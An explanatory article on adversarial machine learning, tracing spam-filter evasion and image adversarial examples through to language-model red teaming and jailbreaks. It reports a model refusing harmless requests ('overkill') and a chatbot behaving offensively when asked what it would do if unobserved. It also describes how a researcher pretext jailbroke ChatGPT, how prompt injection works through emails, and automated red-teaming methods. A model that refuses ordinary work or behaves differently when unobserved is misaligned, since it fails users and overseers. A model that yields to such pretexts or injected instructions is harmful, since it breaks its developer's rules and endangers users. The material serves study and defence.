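# Adversarial examples and language-model red teaming: two problems of adversarial machine learning

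## Terms and a short history of the two traditions

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Its first targets were programs that sort inputs into categories, mainly spam filters and later image-recognition systems. Since about 2023, much of the research has focused on the language models behind chatbots.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network at the time, had labelled correctly. The changes to the pixels were too small for the eye to notice, but AlexNet labelled every altered picture printed in the paper "ostrich".

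The other case comes from the early days of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. ChatGPT normally refused to write abusive or dangerous text. Some users told it that they were researchers studying the harms of language models, and asked for help with test cases of what such a model should not say. The story worked, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) recount in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*

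AlexNet's error was to label the altered pictures as ostriches when they still showed what they had shown before. ChatGPT broke a rule, though the text it produced may have been exactly what the user asked for.

### The terms

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. The simplest sort, a linear classifier, adds up points. Suppose that a spam filter gives a message 2 points for the word "prize" and 1 for "winner", takes off 1.5 for "agenda" and 2 for "minutes", and blocks anything that scores above zero. A message about a prize winner scores 3, so the filter blocks it. The same message with "agenda" and "minutes" tacked on at the end scores −0.5 and gets through, though anyone who opens it reads the same offer. (The numbers are invented; spammers really did this.)

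To do it well, the spammer needs to know which changes to the message move the score fastest. A gradient contains this information, because it gives the rate at which a model's output changes when each input number changes slightly. In a linear filter, the gradient is the list of points. A neural network passes its input through many layers of such sums, with a non-linear step after each, so its gradient varies from one input to the next, but a computer can still calculate it by working backwards through the layers. Developers train the network by calculating how its error depends on each of its internal numbers, called weights, and adjusting them to reduce the error. An attacker can leave the weights alone and use the same method to find how the error depends on each pixel, then adjust the pixels to increase it.

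A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, rather than choosing from a fixed list of answers. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, then a program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The developer first trains the model on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the Internet. Carlini and colleagues explain that the resulting model makes a poor assistant because it reproduces the toxicity and profanity in its training data and does not reliably follow instructions, probably because the Internet contains few examples of instructions paired with answers. The developer then trains the model further. In instruction tuning, the developer shows it requests together with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model to imitate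 their judgements and adjusts the language model towards outputs that the second model rates highly.

Safety training is the part of this later work that teaches the model to refuse or avoid certain behaviour, and the policy is the developer's set of rules about which behaviour. The literature often calls a model trained this way "aligned". Policies rule out grave things, such as instructions for a bomb, and some fairly minor ones. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of how safety training fails, uses the example of asking what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. Any competent model can answer this, but the policy leads it to refuse. A jailbreak is a user input that gets the model to answer anyway.

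A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade and more, analyzes each of the three separately. A spammer, for example, wants his message delivered, may know nothing about the filter except which of his earlier messages arrived, and can change any word as long as the offer stays readable. A malware writer has less freedom, because the altered program must still do its damage.

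The person attacking a chatbot is usually its user, but someone else can plant instructions in an email that the model will read on an honest user's behalf. Researchers call this prompt injection.

What an attacker can do also depends on whether the model has already been trained. Poisoning attacks corrupt a model's training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes one against SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in ordinary mail. Training on the attackers' messages raised the spam score of every word in their dictionary, so legitimate mail containing many of those words was more likely to be sent to the spam folder. Adversarial examples and jailbreaks require no access to the training data, because the attacker chooses only the inputs to a model that has already been trained.

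An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has white-box access, while an ordinary chatbot customer has black-box access. Many cases fall between the two. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call black-box attacks the most practical and justify white-box attacks as a worst-case test. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. Someone attacking an image classifier knows at least what it is for, roughly what kind of images it was trained on, and that its inputs are pixels.

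### From spam filters to ostriches

Many papers date adversarial machine learning from the 2013 experiments in which a neural network classified slightly altered images as ostriches. Biggio and Roli regard this as a clear mistake, which they think led newcomers to keep rediscovering what others had already explored. They put the start at 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek soon after, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could trick a linear filter without making the message much harder to read. Vassilev and colleagues go back further, to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. By 2007 the subject had its own workshop at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

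Spam came first because spam filters were among the earliest uses of machine learning in computer security and faced opponents with money at stake. Spammers misspelled the words that filters looked for and padded messages with innocent ones. In 2005 they began putting the whole text inside an attached image. Filter makers responded with software that read text in images, so spammers covered the images with random noise patterns similar to those in the puzzles websites used to keep out spammers' bots. By 2006, Barreno and colleagues were questioning whether machine learning suited such settings at all.

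In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to choose how to change an input, the method that has dominated the field since. One of the two papers, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, came out of the security tradition. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files, and their attacks only added content, since an attacker cannot feasibly remove content from such a file. They tested attackers with full knowledge of the detector, and also attackers who knew only its general type and had to train a stand-in on similar data and attack that. They concluded that the detectors were easy to evade.

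Szegedy's group wanted to understand what neural networks learn, and had no particular attacker in mind. They found that a tiny change to a picture could strongly affect the predictions of a network that was good at recognising objects, if the change was chosen by optimisation. They had assumed, as most people would have, that such a small change would make no difference. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples", a term still used for inputs altered on purpose so that the model predicts wrongly, although the right answer has not changed.

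A comparison in the same paper shows what "adversarial" means. A classifier still got 51 per cent of handwritten digits right when the images had so much random noise that a person could hardly read them. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth of the size reduced accuracy to zero on the classifiers they were made for. The effects of random noise mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses changes that combine to cause an error.

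A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way to produce such inputs with a single gradient calculation. They changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), one of the many surveys that followed, describes how the network then classified the panda as a gibbon. The panda became the field's standard illustration, and researchers came to work mainly with images. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures and related work in the two years before their survey. The subject is still open. A February 2026 paper on convolutional networks, a standard type of image-recognition network, is titled *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

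The reason for the research also changed when it moved to images. Carlini and colleagues distinguish two motives for studying adversarial examples: to prepare for real adversaries, and to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, whether or not anyone would cause it. For example, researchers may want to know how a self-driving car copes with hostile conditions without believing that someone is trying to crash it. Spam research had the first motive, while much image research had only the second.

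Real attackers' methods can be rather different from those in research papers. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. The investigators found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples on which the detector had been unsure. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images, apparently without using gradients.

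### Red teams

The phrase "red team" comes from war games. In Western forces' Cold War exercises, the enemy side was red, after the flags of the Soviet Union and China, and the home side was blue. The term "red teaming" dates from the 1960s in the United States. In 1984 the US Navy set up a unit called Red Cell, led by a former commander of SEAL Team Six, to stage attacks on the Navy's own installations, including nuclear submarines. The practice also spread to computer security, where organisations employ or hire people to break into their networks and report how they got in, so that the organisations can fix the weaknesses.

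Red teaming is an activity with very few rules about method, whereas an adversarial example is an input. A red team that has to get into a building may pick the lock or ask the receptionist to let it in. Image researchers worked under a tighter constraint, which was roughly that they could change an image by no more than a small, fixed amount.

Red teaming reached language models in 2022. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) lists a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues among the efforts to teach models to refuse. The word "jailbreak" was borrowed at about the same time from phones, where it meant exploiting a flaw in a locked-down device to install software that the manufacturer had not authorised. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) distinguish jailbreaking, which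 is getting round a model's safeguards, from red teaming, which is the whole process of finding out what harm a model can do, helping to reduce it and measuring whether the remedy worked.

After ChatGPT came out, the public also began posting jailbreaks on social media. For some time, nearly all of them were written by hand and gave the model a role to play or a plausible pretext like the one in the opening case. This method was closer to a confidence trick than to the gradient-based attacks on image classifiers that researchers had studied over the previous decade.

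### The two lines meet

Researchers brought the two traditions together in 2023. Carlini and colleagues observed that there were many anecdotes about people getting round a chatbot's training, but that it was hard to build a science on anecdotes. Machine-learning researchers already had ten years of experience with adversarial examples, so Carlini and colleagues combined the two and asked whether aligned models stay aligned when an attacker optimises the input against them. These inputs did not have to tell a story or even make sense. Shortly before, Qi and colleagues had put similar work online, in which they fed altered images, some made from a photograph of a panda, to language models that accept pictures.

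The vocabulary has been unsettled ever since. Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified input that induces "misclassification or misbehavior" in a model, and "misbehavior" is broad enough to cover most jailbreaks. Yet the same document has separate taxonomies for attacks on classifiers and attacks on generative models, and only the generative one has a heading for misuse, where jailbreaks mainly belong. Qi and colleagues treat adversarial examples as one means of jailbreaking, and jailbreaks as one concern of red teaming. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe a single field whose problems became less clearly defined as it moved from spam and images to language models. Two of the four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had also worked on the 2023 paper on adversarial alignment.

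In a decade of work on classifiers, researchers learned a lot about which defences fail and how to detect those that only seem to work. How much of this applies to chatbots depends on whether fooling a classifier and getting a language model to break its policy are the same problem, two separate problems, or whether one is a special case of the other.

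## Adversarial examples: inputs that make a model predict wrongly

Researchers can state the problem of fooling a classifier in one line. Given an input x with true label y, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The classifier f takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns a label. For example, x might be a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x contains 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The change δ is a list of the same length, containing the amount the attacker adds to each number. The attacker succeeds if the classifier gives the altered photograph any label other than the correct one, y.

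The double bars mean the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. Image researchers mostly measure size with the ℓ∞ norm ("L-infinity"), which is the largest change to any single number. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every colour value in the picture by up to 8 of the 255 steps between none of that colour and all of it. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and lets the attacker concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. The ℓ0 norm counts how many numbers have changed, whatever the amount. The spammer who added "agenda" and "minutes" to his message made a change of ℓ0 size 2.

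An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, as in the condition above. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label t, and the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match. His attack is untargeted because he needs the copyright detector to miss the match but does not care how it labels the video. Someone who impersonates a specific person at a face-recognition checkpoint needs a targeted attack. Targeted attacks are at least as hard as untargeted ones, since any change that produces the label t also produces a wrong label.

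The formula leaves out what the attacker knows, so a claim that a classifier is robust has to state it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences, gives an example of a complete claim: 90 per cent accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255), when the attacker has full white-box access. Other researchers can test such a claim, but they have to do so under the conditions it states, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to such work. If a defence is meant to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 may show that it has little practical use, but does not disprove the claim.

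### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how changes too small to notice can flip a label. Suppose it takes 1,000 numbers as input, gives each a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and answers "yes" when the weighted sum, its score, is above zero. One example scores +0.05. An attacker who may change each number by at most 0.01 lowers every number with a positive weight and raises every number with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 0.1, to −0.05, and the answer becomes "no".

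With only ten inputs, the same attack would move the score by 0.001 and would not change the label. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that, in general, the attacker can move the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each input separately, so the attacker can move the score further when there are more inputs, even with the same budget. Even a tiny CIFAR-10 picture has more than 3,000 inputs, and an ordinary photograph has millions.

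If the attacker chose the direction of each of the 1,000 changes by coin toss, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.003.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6 per cent of the digits wrong before the attack and 99 per cent after it. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. Researchers disagree about whether neural networks fail for the same reason as linear classifiers, but the attack works on neural networks with little change.

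### Finding the change with gradients

Against a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss L, the measure of error that developers reduce during training. The loss is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. He moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises it:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. This single calculation, called the fast gradient sign method, changed the model's prediction for the panda image to "gibbon".

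This δ is the most damaging change within the budget for a linear classifier, but it may not be for a network, because the gradient describes how the loss behaves very close to x and may be different a full step away. The attack still often works. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked this way mislabelled 89.4 per cent of the altered digits and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6 per cent.

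The attacker can improve on the guess by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes it for CIFAR-10. The attack starts from a random change within the budget. It computes the gradient at the altered picture, then moves every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. If any value is now more than 8/255 from its value in the original picture, the program moves it back to that limit, which is the "projection" in the name. It then repeats the process from the new picture. Bartoldson and colleagues used 10 steps to attack a network during training and 40 to test it. For a targeted attack, the program lowers the loss for the label t instead of raising the loss for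 y.

PGD works because pixel values are continuous, or nearly so. The attacker can nudge a pixel, see how the loss changes, and nudge it again.

### Training on attacks

Developers can use the same search for defence. In adversarial training, they attack the network while training it and adjust its weights to reduce its error on the altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with the single-step attack, counting errors on ordinary and altered digits equally. The error rate on single-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2 per cent for one kind of noise and 90.4 per cent for another.

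The figure of 17.9 per cent covers only one attack, though, and a longer search might have found more errors. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with the formulation that researchers now use, which puts PGD inside the training and treats the whole as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

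For each training picture, the attacker picks the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. The developer picks the weights θ that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. In practice, the computer runs a few PGD steps against the current network to search for δ, updates the weights on the resulting pictures, and then attacks the next batch from scratch, because changes that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

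Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that adversarial training with a ten-step PGD attack takes nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training. The method is also approximate, because PGD may miss the worst change to an input. The network then trains on an easier one, and its developers may believe it is safer than it is. Such overestimates were common in the early literature. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

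### Proving that no attack exists

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, since a better one might succeed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls robustness "a negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. A certified guarantee does this for one input x at a time. It is a mathematical proof that the classifier gives the same label to x + δ for every δ within the budget.

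The sizes of the weights in the linear classifier above add up to 10, so an attacker with budget ε can lower the score by at most 10ε. The score is 0.05, so we can prove, without testing any attacks, that none can change the label when ε is below 0.005.

Neural networks are much harder to certify. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing exactly how large a change a network can withstand is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Researchers settle for conservative proofs. One approach starts with the range of values each pixel could take under attack and computes the range of values each layer could then produce. The input is certified if the true label has the highest score everywhere in the final ranges. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the proof can fail even when no attack could change the prediction.

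A classifier's real robust accuracy lies between the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and that have a certificate, and the share that it still labels correctly under the best known attack. Researchers usually quote the second figure, which is an upper bound. RobustBench, the leaderboard to which most papers on image robustness refer, accepts certified models, but its maintainers say that they mostly follow defences that do well against actual attacks.

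A certificate also covers only changes within the budget. If the attacker rotates the picture by a few degrees, many pixels change by more than ε, so the proof no longer applies.

### What the budget stands for

The budget is meant to keep the original label correct. Without it, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The classifier would correctly answer "dog", but the formula would record an error because y is still "cat". Rando and colleagues explain that researchers adopted a limit on the norm as a proxy for visual similarity. If every pixel stays close to its original value, researchers assume that the picture still shows a cat and keep the old label without asking anyone to look. This makes testing easy, because a program can attack 10,000 pictures and mark the results by itself.

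Goodfellow and colleagues gave a stricter justification for limiting the size of changes. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not respond to changes below that size. But the standard CIFAR-10 budget is eight times as large, and its only justification is that people supposedly still see the same object.

Sometimes the budget excludes changes that make no difference to a person. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left is hardly noticeable, but for most pictures it is a large change by any of these norms. Gilmer and colleagues also reproduce a set of pictures that are all equally far from an original in ℓ2 distance, though some look almost identical to it and others very different.

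The budget can also allow changes that alter the right answer. Bartoldson and colleagues tested their best network on the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and it got 2,629 wrong. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these pictures. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39 per cent of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the picture now seemed to show something else. The rest did not clearly show anything. Removing the invalid pictures from the test raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent.

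Three raters from one research team are a small sample, and CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to make out even unaltered. But the same people did about 25 per cent better on the unaltered versions, so the attack must have caused most of the errors. The problem may also get worse as defences improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and colleagues that altered pictures fool people more easily when the attack targeted a robust network. A plausible explanation is that meaningless patterns don't change a robust network's prediction, so the attacker has to change what the picture shows.

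### Attackers who ignore the budget

Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers have no reason to stay within a budget. They examined well over fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same rules in all of them: the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it by up to ε. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found no convincing example.

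Most attackers have more freedom than that. The man who streams the boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because his viewers will put up with the changes to see the fight. Spammers and malware writers can compose their inputs from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition can show it anything. Gilmer and colleagues order such cases by what the attacker has to preserve, from an exact likeness of a given original, through its content or just a normal appearance, to nothing.

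Papers on defences usually gave the example of a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it. Vassilev and colleagues still include misread stop signs among the field's well-known cases. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This would require no knowledge of machine learning and would work in any light and from any angle. Wind already knocks signs down from time to time, so the designers of self-driving cars have to allow for missing signs anyway.

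Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the panda paper, also co-wrote this critique and *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which proposed dropping the budget altogether. It planned a contest in which defenders would build a model to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers with full access to the model could submit any picture. Since an original label would no longer settle what a picture showed, human judges would have to agree unanimously that it was obviously a bird or obviously a bicycle. The model could decline to answer when unsure, but it would have to answer on at least 80 per cent of a set of ordinary pictures and get those right. A single confident mistake would defeat it, and the first model to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

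The contest's rules are much closer to what people want from a secure classifier, but the human judges made it slow. The organisers planned to accept at most ten attacks a day from each team, while a researcher can test thousands of ε-bounded attacks in an afternoon.

The standard reply to both critiques is that resistance to small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Rando and colleagues make this argument, and add that the narrow test let researchers compare methods numerically. Such resistance is necessary because an attacker who may do anything may also make a small change, so a classifier that fails the small-change test also fails the unlimited one. This is a good argument if the aim is a classifier that never makes a mistake, as it was in the bird-or-bicycle contest, but it is less convincing for a particular product. A car that can cope with a missing stop sign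 can probably cope with a misread one, so it matters less whether its classifier resists tiny changes.

It is well established that robustness to small changes is not sufficient. Brown and colleagues point out that a defence against small changes to every pixel gives no protection against a small rotation. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust classifiers sort pictures as people do. They took four strong robust classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best was right on 79.7 per cent of ordinary pictures and 62.3 per cent of attacked ones. They then used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels,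 ten for each picture.

Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with one of the other three. The average had to be 50 per cent, because people had to side with exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers each time, but the narrow range shows that none of the four stood out as more human than the rest. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Because the pictures were still chosen to be difficult for robust classifiers, these figures are weak evidence of how often such a model would differ from people on ordinary photographs.

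### Where robust image classification stands

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the current standard. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth works by trial and error, without gradients. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results for all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard and compares them with those of undefended models. The table gives the most robust model in each category, with accuracies in per cent. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 image categories.

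| Test | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.00 |

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under attack. The top CIFAR-10 model therefore gets 6.4 per cent of unaltered pictures wrong, and nearly a quarter wrong under AutoAttack. These errors remain more than a decade after the ostrich examples, even though the pictures are thumbnail-sized and there are only ten categories. Robust accuracy on ImageNet is lower still, although the perturbation budget there is only half as large.

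In July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so the best results had not changed since then. All four leading models in the table use MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training.

More computing power would improve robustness, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of many sizes on different amounts of data, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent. Their human study gave nearly the same figure for people, 90.46 per cent, assuming that people would correctly label every attacked picture the network got right. They estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. They conclude that progress will have to come from better training methods and network designs, and from attacks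 that don't change a picture's correct label.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures, and Bunzel complains that papers on defences rarely mention this. The last column of the table exaggerates the loss, because the best undefended models often have better designs or more training data. A fairer comparison is with an undefended network of the same design. On ImageNet, Bunzel found such a match for all 30 robust models, which were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than their matches. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, he often had to use a similar design instead, and the average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points.

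This weakens the case for treating robustness to small changes as a first step towards security. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone would want a stop-sign classifier that resists small changes but reads ordinary signs less accurately. A car passes ordinary signs every day and may never pass one altered by 4/255.

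## Red teaming and jailbreaks: eliciting what the developer forbids

Every picture in CIFAR-10 comes with a correct label, so a program can count a classifier's mistakes. Requests to a chatbot have no such labels, because each developer decides what its model should answer. Developers may differ, for example, on whether a model should explain how to cut down a stop sign.

The developer decides what the model must not output and records that decision in a policy. An output that breaks one of the policy's rules is a violation. Users write jailbreaks to produce violations, but a model can also break the rules when nobody is trying to make it, for example by giving out a hospital's phone number as its own. Red teaming is the search for failures, whether or not they require an attacker.

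### What a policy contains

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a published policy of this kind. It opens with three goals: release models that empower developers and users, keep them from causing serious harm, and protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. Because the goals sometimes conflict, the document ranks instructions by authority.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), instructions can come from OpenAI, from a developer who builds a product on the model, or from the user, and if two of them conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rule against helping someone make a bomb. The rule against abuse is only a default, so a user can override it by asking the model to insult him for fun, but the same insult would break the policy if he had not asked for it.

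Some defaults are easier to change than others. The model may adjust its tone to the conversation without anyone asking, but it should stay truthful and objective unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

The *Model Spec* also contains short examples of good and bad replies. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply sets out a plan, while the bad one starts with ethical questions for the user to consider. A model can therefore violate its policy by being too cautious. *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of red teaming by Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), calls the refusal of harmless requests "overkill". Its example is a model that will not explain how to "kill a python process", which means stopping a computer program.

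Users usually have to accept a separate usage policy on what they may do with the product. Lin and colleagues compared OpenAI's policy with Meta's and found that both forbid uses that are illegal or could cause physical harm. A user can break such a policy without any violation by the model. For example, the model may do nothing wrong by writing a polite letter about an unpaid invoice, which the user then uses in a fraud.

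Meta has a much shorter policy for Llama Guard, a separate classifier that screens a language model's inputs and outputs. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reprints it in full. The policy briefly defines 14 categories of unsafe response, such as violent crimes, hate, privacy and elections. Some definitions are easy to apply, such as the one that covers any response containing erotica. Others, such as defamation, require outside knowledge, because the response must be verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Another category covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice, which many people go to a chatbot to get. A detailed answer about someone's tax return could violate this policy but be what another developer wants.

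### From written rules to refusals

To teach a model a rule, a developer needs examples of replies that follow it and replies that break it. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, collected such examples by paying people to chat with a language model and try to make it say harmful things. At each turn the model gave two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. The team used these choices to train a preference model, the second model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, to give harmful replies low scores.

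The team used the record of attacks on one model to train safer ones. It used the scores for reinforcement learning and for rejection sampling, in which the language model wrote 16 replies and the user saw only those with the best scores.

Ganguli and colleagues chose to let the workers decide what counted as "harmful" rather than define it, so the new models learned a policy that nobody had written down. OpenAI now starts by writing down the behaviour it wants, then trains models to behave that way and tests whether they do.

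OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. Training can lag behind the text, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. It can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation that users will create. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. The last two reasons help explain jailbreaks, since a person who wants a forbidden answer can keep inventing situations that the training did not cover.

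Testers also base their test categories on developers' rules. Lin and colleagues describe a team that drew 11 kinds of risk from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and wrote harmful instructions for each. Another team divided harm into five broad areas, 12 types and 61 specific harms. A tester can send a model the requests listed under each category and count the refusals, but the count leaves out any request that nobody thought to list.

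### Two studies from 2022

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives Tay as an example of what human testers miss. Paying people to write tests is expensive, which limits how many they can write, so the researchers, most of them at DeepMind, had a language model write the tests instead.

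"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" describes a set-up in which one model wrote a question, a chatbot answered it, and a classifier decided whether the answer was offensive. Both the question writer and the chatbot were Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights. The chatbot was given a hand-written introduction that described how it should behave. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher that the researchers trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

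In the simplest test, the team gave the question-writing model the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. Of the half a million questions it produced, 18,444 (3.7 per cent) drew offensive replies. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for questions that drew such replies, and the rate rose to over 40 per cent. But a search that aims only for success may find the same weakness thousands of times, and 78 per cent of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot behaved badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it.

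Many of the questions that drew offensive replies were harmless. When asked to name two things it loved about the user, the chatbot said the user was friendly and, unlike some humans, not an idiot. The classifier rated only 2.3 per cent of the simplest method's questions as offensive, compared with 36 per cent of those written by paid human adversaries. This suggests the people mostly tried to provoke the chatbot, while the program also found failures that an ordinary user might run into.

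Earlier gradient-based searches had found inputs that made language models produce offensive text, but many were gibberish and gave little idea of what was wrong with the model. Perez and colleagues wanted questions in normal language because any failures would be easier to trace. The chatbot they tested kept telling a joke about a dyslexic man, for example, and the team found the joke 546 times in the training data, where a developer could remove it.

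The same method also found other failures. In the half-million conversations, the team found 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words of training data. They also generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 replies contained one. Some of the numbers were real, including a suicide helpline's, which the chatbot gave when suicide had not been mentioned, and a hospital's, which it gave as its own.

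The results depend on the classifier, which may miss harmful replies, and on the range of questions the writer produces. If no question draws a bad reply, the chatbot is probably safe with similar questions, but it may still fail on others.

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 workers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights). Each size had four versions: a plain language model, one prompted with 14 examples of good behaviour, one that used rejection sampling, and one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The workers did not know which version they were talking to. After each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings they succeeded about 35 per cent of the time.

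The models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, though the researchers thought this was partly because these models dodged questions. In the best-known result, the models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other three versions did not. The evidence for this trend is weaker than it appears, because it comes from a preference model's scores, and the models had been trained to get high scores from a preference model of this kind. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size.

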